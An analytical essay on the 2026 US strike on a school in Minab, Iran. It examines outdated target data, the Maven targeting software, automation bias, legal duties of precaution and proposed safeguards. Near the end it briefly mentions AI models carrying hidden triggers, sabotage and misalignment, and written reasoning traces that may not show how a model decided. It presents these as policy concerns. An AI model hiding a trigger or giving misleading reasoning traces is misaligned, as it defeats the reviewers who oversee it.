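Former officers told Albergotti that such a building would normally have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, on a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. People would have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. The software was therefore available mainly for targets that someone already doubted, and it seems that nobody had doubts about this building.

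American doctrine also includes a separate, optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

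The accounts also conflict over whether people or software put the school on that day's target list. Klare writes that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Albergotti's sources describe a list that people had built. Software may have assembled the day's targets from that list, in which case it carried over an error that was already there.

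### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. A preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault by 11 March, but people briefed on it told The New York Times that they still did not know why staff had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth how the military had used AI in the strikes.

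The military opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By June the investigation was in its final stages. In July lawmakers demanded the findings, Reuters reported (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

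### What would have happened without the software

Four explanations of the strike have received the most attention. One way to compare them is to ask what each implies would have happened if the staffs had had the same database but no Maven.

| Explanation | Main cause | The same war without Maven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error in old data (Albergotti, March) | Analysts missed the conversion or did not record it in the right place | The strike probably still happens |
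| Several failures together (Bloomberg, September) | Old intelligence and images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI | Analysts might catch the mistake if they have more time and people |
| Palantir's denial (September) | Something other than the software | No difference |
| The UN mission's finding (September) | A reckless failure to verify the target | The strike still happens unless someone verifies the target properly |

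The first explanation best accounts for the origin of the error. The wrong entry existed years before the war, and staffs can make this mistake without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the staff had picked the wrong building and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error at Minab.

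But the origin of the error does not explain why nobody stopped it. Bloomberg's sources said that staffs had relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Those hours would have helped only if analysts had spent them looking for newer pictures or public information about the site. Several earlier reviews, presumably under less time pressure than in a war, had not corrected the entry. A slower review might have made a difference, but this is far from certain.

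Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes further than the findings he reports. These come from officials involved in an unreleased review, who list AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. A person who loses half their colleagues and gets faster software will probably rely on the software more, so the effects of AI and staffing cuts are hard to separate.

Speed could also have mattered for a reason unrelated to review. If, without Maven, the United States could have struck only, say, 300 targets on the first day, it might have struck the school later. Schools usually close once bombing begins, so a strike two days later might have hit an empty building. But the Guards' navy was one of the campaign's main targets, and planners might have put its bases among the first 300 anyway.

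Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is consistent with what is known about the old database entry. People may still have relied on the software too much, because a program can work as designed while its users wrongly assume that it has checked something. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

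The UN mission's finding hardly depends on the software. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". It said that the United States targeted the school intentionally, meaning that someone aimed at that building and was reckless about what it was. It did not say that anyone knew children were inside. The mission and the American officials both describe a failure to check old information, and differ mainly in how they judge the people responsible.

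Lawyers have also argued over whether human error and AI are separate explanations. Lawfare holds that the problem is the Defense Department's conduct, not the presence of AI, and points to earlier mistaken strikes, such as the August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Völkerrechtsblog replies that targeting software shapes how people process intelligence and reach decisions, so any search for the human error has to consider the software too. Suppose two officers receive the same wrong entry, but one sees a red symbol and a recommended missile, while the other sees the symbol with the words "last image: 2019". Approving the strike would be a human error in either case, but the second officer is less likely to make it.

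### If one entry in a hundred is out of date

Minab was one target among 13,000, and a small rate of error can still mean a large number of mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 per cent of the entries behind those targets were out of date. Then

13,000 × 0.01 = 130

wrong targets would depend on review to stop them. Many might be empty sheds or abandoned radar sites. If one in ten had become a place where civilians lived, worked or studied, there would be 13 such places on the list.

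If reviewers caught 70 per cent of the errors, a high rate compared with those in the experiments on automation bias, they would miss 39 of the 130. If they caught 20 per cent, they would miss 104.

These catch rates assume that the reviewers have some evidence of the mistake. If the staff gives them only the outdated entry and picture that produced the nomination, their checks are not independent, and they may catch almost none of the mistakes.

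Looking for fresh evidence may take less time than it seems. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare an entry with a new image and a public map, checking 13,000 entries would take about 2,170 hours, or a week's work for 54 people. The first day's 1,000 targets would take 21 people one eight-hour day. Some sites would take much longer, and the analysts would need good images and people who read Persian. But the United States had kept its list of fixed sites for decades, and it chose when to start the war.

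A missile launcher can drive away in 20 minutes, so a staff may have to decide quickly with whatever information it has. The school at Minab had stood behind its own wall for about ten years, so the speed of the campaign is a weaker excuse for a mistake like that one than for a mistake about a vehicle.

A staff can also estimate how much of its target list is out of date without checking every entry. If it checks 300 entries at random and finds none out of date, it can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the whole list is out of date. On a list of 13,000, that could mean up to 130 errors, so the staff would still need to look closely at targets near homes or schools.

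### Central Command's changes

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information about civilian activity around targets. It has also strengthened its rules for reviewing planned targets and updating the information on them before a strike.

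These changes are relevant to Palantir's denial. If engineers had to add or extend these functions after February, the earlier version probably did not make such checks routinely. That is not a malfunction, since perhaps nobody had asked for the checks. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features in AI tools and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can make such mistakes happen faster.

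Using AI to check targets instead of only proposing them could help greatly. If 130 of 13,000 entries were out of date, and the software flagged 90 per cent of these along with 5 per cent of the correct ones, it would raise about 760 flags, 117 of them on outdated entries. At ten minutes per entry, analysts could check the flagged entries in about 127 hours, compared with 2,170 hours for the whole list. But the software would miss 13 outdated entries, and automation bias would make analysts less likely to question them. Analysts who know that 85 per cent of the flags are false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones.

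Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps. This would have had a good chance of finding the school at Minab, but it would be less reliable against an enemy who expected it. Iran could list a missile depot as a primary school, or delete a real school from the map in the hope of embarrassing the attacker afterwards. Public information can be a good reason to review a target, but targeting staff would be unwise to add or remove targets on that basis alone.

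Maven's most worrying limit is that it still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If an analyst corrects this week's targets but nobody changes the official entry, another headquarters could still propose the same building next year. The 2019 analyst's note failed in much the same way. Some defence officials and outside experts remain concerned that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

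### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard five witnesses on military AI. Oliverio (2026) draws on their testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* to ask whether human judgement still means much when software influences targeting faster than people can verify it.

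Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed can make it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

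Mysyshyn's three conditions are useful because they can fail separately. At Minab, the reviewers had the authority to object, and they may well have had the time, since planners had probably put the base on the list long before. According to unnamed officials, they lacked information that an analyst had recorded seven years earlier, so another hour with the same file might not have helped.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted Congress to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is. He proposed asking whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators can audit its decisions. The first question is important for image recognition, where a small change in a picture can change the label, but an outdated database entry is a much more ordinary error. His point about audits applies to Minab.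 With a log of which images each reviewer opened, how old they were and how long the reviewer looked at them, investigators could tell whether people had relied on the software for a check that nobody made.

Feldstein, who also testified, told O'Connor he had a related worry about scale. Software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations that one design flaw can affect a great many targets. A program that doesn't account for the age of its photographs will misjudge every building that has changed since they were taken, not just one, as a tired analyst might by misreading a single photograph.

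The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but Albergotti's sources said that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. To question the entry for the school, they would have needed a newer photograph, the 2019 note, or at least a date on the screen showing how old their picture was.

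## Rules and safeguards for human decisions

An armed force could require its developers to show a date beside every target photograph. The main American rule on autonomy in war does not require this, because it applies to weapons and not to software that recommends targets. Some other rules do cover such software, mostly by regulating the people who use it.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it reach software that only recommends? |
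| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty so far | Probably not, even if they produce one |
| Duty to take feasible precautions | Binding on every country at war | Yes, because it binds the people who plan and approve attacks |
| Legal review of new weapons | Binding on the countries that joined the treaty | Lawyers disagree |

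### Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, issued the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. It lists causes of failure in these weapons, including human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. All of these can also affect a system that only gives advice, but the current version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support has received too little attention because of a flawed presumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it shapes the use of force without carrying it out.

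Even for weapons, the directive sets a review procedure and bans nothing. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the phrase has never been clearly defined, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

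A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates the human role, since the directive also allows weapons that fire unless someone stops them. The statement adds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. This is legally sound, but it gives the operator no new way to check a target.

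The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, but the Pentagon apparently did not publish the new text by that date. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update could lead to faster fielding, compressed testing and less room for commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). He described these as dangers to American troops and allies, which is reasonable given the Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

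### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and it mentions automation bias. Governments that endorse it say they will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, test systems for well-defined uses, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems. But the declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors, so outsiders cannot tell whether an army's training has improved.

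Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can stop a treaty. In November 2026 the countries agreed to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. The countries did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes to the United States and Russia.

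A treaty might not have changed much for battle management systems. The negotiations covered weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Maven sends a fire order only after a person approves it, so such a treaty would probably not cover Maven, even if that person gave the order little attention.

### Feasible precautions

The duty to take precautions applies most widely because it does not depend on the kind of tool. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the article reflects customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined, according to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a retired US Army lawyer's legal analysis of the Minab strike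 for Just Security.

What is feasible depends on the time, resources and access available. The launcher by the river, for example, could drive off in 20 minutes. The drone is already overhead, so the major can feasibly check the live video for ambulances or patients, but it isn't feasible to send a patrol across the river to ask about the barn.

Attackers can do much more to verify a target when it is a fixed building. Orenstein argues that feasibility requires at least reasonably current target data. He finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with that standard, because the data was years old, the site could not move, and unclassified satellite pictures showed a school.

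Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare old and new photographs in seconds, an army that has the program will struggle to argue that it had no time to compare them.

Orenstein writes that if Maven took in the old entry without checking it, the software may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the more general point that AI can amplify existing failures.

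### A commander's reasonable belief

An attack on a school is on its face a violation of the law, because the target must actually be military. Orenstein explains that the United States qualifies this rule by treating a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful as enough to satisfy the obligation. Commanders can act only on the information they have at the time. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful, though it may reduce the commander's blame.

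Software makes it harder to judge whether a commander's belief is "reasonable". Suppose two commanders approve the same wrong target on the same program's advice. One has seen a recent picture and knows that the program was right 95 per cent of the time in similar terrain, while the other knows only that the program is popular. Both sincerely believe the advice, but the first has much better grounds for doing so. For this reason, Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard. The law does not set a minimum accuracy, so a good test record can support a commander's belief but cannot replace a check of the target.

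Orenstein treats failing to take all reasonable measures to verify the target as a separate violation. Targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify, and they cannot pass it to the intelligence agency that supplied the entry.

It is harder to settle whether such a failure is a war crime. In March, Orenstein thought a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed, because the statute requires intent and knowledge and nobody involved seemed to know about the school. In September, the UN mission relied on recklessness instead. The disagreement is partly about law, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient to convict for attacks on civilians. It also depends on facts that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may contain, such as whether anyone had received a warning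 about the site.

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. But he says the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update the database.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol requires countries to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. A missile clearly needs this review, but it is less clear whether a program that recommends where to send the missile does.

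Legal reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare could include decision support software, because a target recommendation can affect who dies as much as the choice of missile does, and the word "method" seems broad enough to cover a way of choosing targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such reviews to be mandatory. However, a recommendation injures nobody until a person acts on it, and a very broad reading of "method" would also include maps and spreadsheets. One workable boundary would be to review software that nominates or ranks targets, or estimates civilian casualties, and leave out software that schedules trucks.

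Maven's developers revised their software in 90-day cycles, so a single review would soon be out of date. Reviewers could instead list the changes that would require a new review, such as a retrained model or a new kind of target. But they would still be examining the system and not each entry in its database, so Maven could have passed with the school at Minab still on the target list.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

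In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to turn the armed forces into an "AI-first" fighting force. It also called for a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

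Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one designation of the company as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

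On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see keeping Claude integrated in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In the latest reported step, in October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

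The Pentagon argues that it should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, treats this point as central to the ruling. A commander would be in trouble if a supplier withdrew a model halfway through a war. Supporters of contract limits argue that they can fill gaps in the law while Congress decides. But Anthropic's limit on weapons concerned full autonomy, so it would not have stopped Claude from summarising intelligence or ranking targets for a person to approve, and the rules for decision support will stay much the same whoever wins in court.

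### The defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

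The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. It gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that systems work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without the staff to run the tests.

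Committee provisions become law only if they survive negotiations between the House and Senate. The compromise bill of December 2026 authorises $1.14 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones.

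### The Trump–Xi talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks contained that agreement.

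Even Bessent's version would require little of decision support, since an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man would count as "involved". A stronger agreement would specify what the person has to check, and would need a way for each side to verify the other's compliance. Verification is difficult when the evidence is inside classified targeting software.

### What each safeguard would catch

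One way to judge the proposed safeguards is to try them on earlier failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it could catch | Failure it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of scope | Patriot running for days in 1991, when its designers expected hours | An outdated entry in a familiar kind of target list |
| Test of data | Image models trained in deserts and used in green terrain | The Vincennes crew misreading correct altitudes |
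| Test of human use | Altitude displays that the Vincennes crew had trouble following | Patriot losing a Scud without alerting anyone |
| Named responsible officer and logs | Approvals of Lavender's targets in 20 seconds | A careful officer with an outdated file |
| Incident reporting | Patriot's false alarms, which test crews saw before 2003 | A fault that nobody has noticed |
| Expiry date on target data | The school at Minab | A building that changed use last week |
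| Operator certification | The lack of practice with false alarms among the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | A wrong label that the operator has no way to check |
| Minimum review time | Hurried approvals | A slow review of the wrong evidence |

CSET published the tests of scope, data and human use in 2025, building on *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024). The test of scope separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but no amount of data will make it certain what an enemy commander will do next. The test of data is whether the training data supports the system's conclusions. This is a problem for any program that predicts combat, because data about wars is scarce and enemies try to distort it. The test of human use covers the person and the machine as one system,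 so a good program with a confusing screen can fail.

CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and under what conditions their staff may use a system. It also wants military units to have a responsible AI officer who records flaws and mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. Reporting is useful because one crew sees too few errors to notice a pattern. If a crew meets an error about once in 50 shifts, as in the earlier Patriot example, 100 crews that each work one shift a day will meet about two errors a day in total. A shared repository could reveal a pattern in a week that one crew would not see in a year. But the reports have to reach someone who can correct the system, which the 2019 note about Minab did not.

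Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations:

1. **Accountability.** Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, name one responsible person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and review every such target at each stage.
2. **Research.** Test systems in realistic simulations, and develop ways to detect sabotage and misalignment.
3. **Buying standards.** Require suppliers to show that their systems resist manipulation and follow commanders' intent.
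4. **Training.** Teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail.

Of these proposals, only the second and third directly address a model with a hidden trigger, which a busy reviewer has almost no chance of spotting. Congress has already ordered a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and the memo recommends more testing in the meantime.

Repeated reviews are less effective than they seem. If two reviewers each catch 45 per cent of errors independently, about 30 per cent of errors (0.55 × 0.55) get past both. If both read the same outdated file, the share could stay close to 55 per cent or even exceed it, so the second reviewer should start from different evidence. The memo also calls for logs and readable traces of a model's reasoning. Logs of which pictures an officer opened would be solid evidence, but a model's written reasoning may not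 show how it reached its answer.

An expiry date on each target-list entry would stop staff from nominating the target after that date until someone had checked the entry again. Suppose 0.2 per cent of buildings on a list of 13,000 change use each year. If nobody has checked the list for ten years, about 257 entries will be wrong. If analysts check every entry once a year, about 13 will be wrong at any given time. At ten minutes per entry, this takes 2,170 hours a year, little more than one full-time job, though real lists are longer and some sites take hours. Each check has to include a new picture of the site. Reviewers had left the Minab entry unchanged several times, and letting them renew it with a click would have made that even easier.

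CSET wants operators in lethal operations to pass an examination, and their units to renew their certification regularly. The trial with trained physicians suggests that attending a course does not prove skill, so the exam should include planted errors. It would need many, because even with 20 and a pass mark of 14, an officer who normally catches 70 per cent of errors would fail about four times in ten. One who normally catches 45 per cent would have about a 2 per cent chance of passing. People are also more alert in an exam than on a night shift. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images during ordinary work. A headquarters could do the same in exercises, but in a live system a planted target that went unnoticed could lead to a real strike.

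A minimum review time is simple to enforce, and a rule of ten minutes per target would limit one officer to 48 approvals in an eight-hour shift. But an officer can spend the ten minutes reading something else, and a ship with 84 seconds to stop a missile couldn't follow the rule at all. The rule would work best for fixed targets, ideally with a checklist.

### The case against stricter limits

Opponents of stricter limits argue, first, that delay leads to deaths. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, ten more minutes of review may protect people near the launcher but endanger people in the city. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made the general point in October 2026, rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The spokesperson was talking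 about weapons that stop drones, where seconds matter.

How much a delay hinders an attack depends heavily on the target. If launchers stay in place for up to 40 minutes, with every length of stay equally likely, ten more minutes of review lets another quarter of them escape. The same ten minutes hinders an attack on a naval building that has stood for decades almost not at all. The duty to take feasible precautions already allows for this difference, and a rule on review times could do so too.

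Another argument against safeguards is that rivals will not wait. If Chinese staffs can plan in minutes while American staffs take days, the United States may lose a war by holding back, and a voluntary declaration that China has not endorsed offers little protection. Trabucco and Larsen take the risks seriously but still think Denmark would benefit from using more AI in command to process information faster and improve decisions. This is a good argument against rules that slow every decision, but a weaker one against logs, expiry dates and planted errors, since armies can do most of that work in peacetime. An accurate target list is also a military advantage, because missiles fired at a school by mistake cannot be used against warships.

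Supporters of the software also point out that staffs without it make terrible mistakes. People using old-fashioned databases bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the Vincennes crew misread correct data. If software makes half as many errors as an unaided staff, people will die because of a rule that keeps it out of use. Comparing the two requires evidence about both, but armed forces have published far more about how fast their software works than about how often it is wrong. The Senate committee's repository would help measure the software's errors. Armies would also have to count the mistakes their staffs make without it on the same kinds of target.
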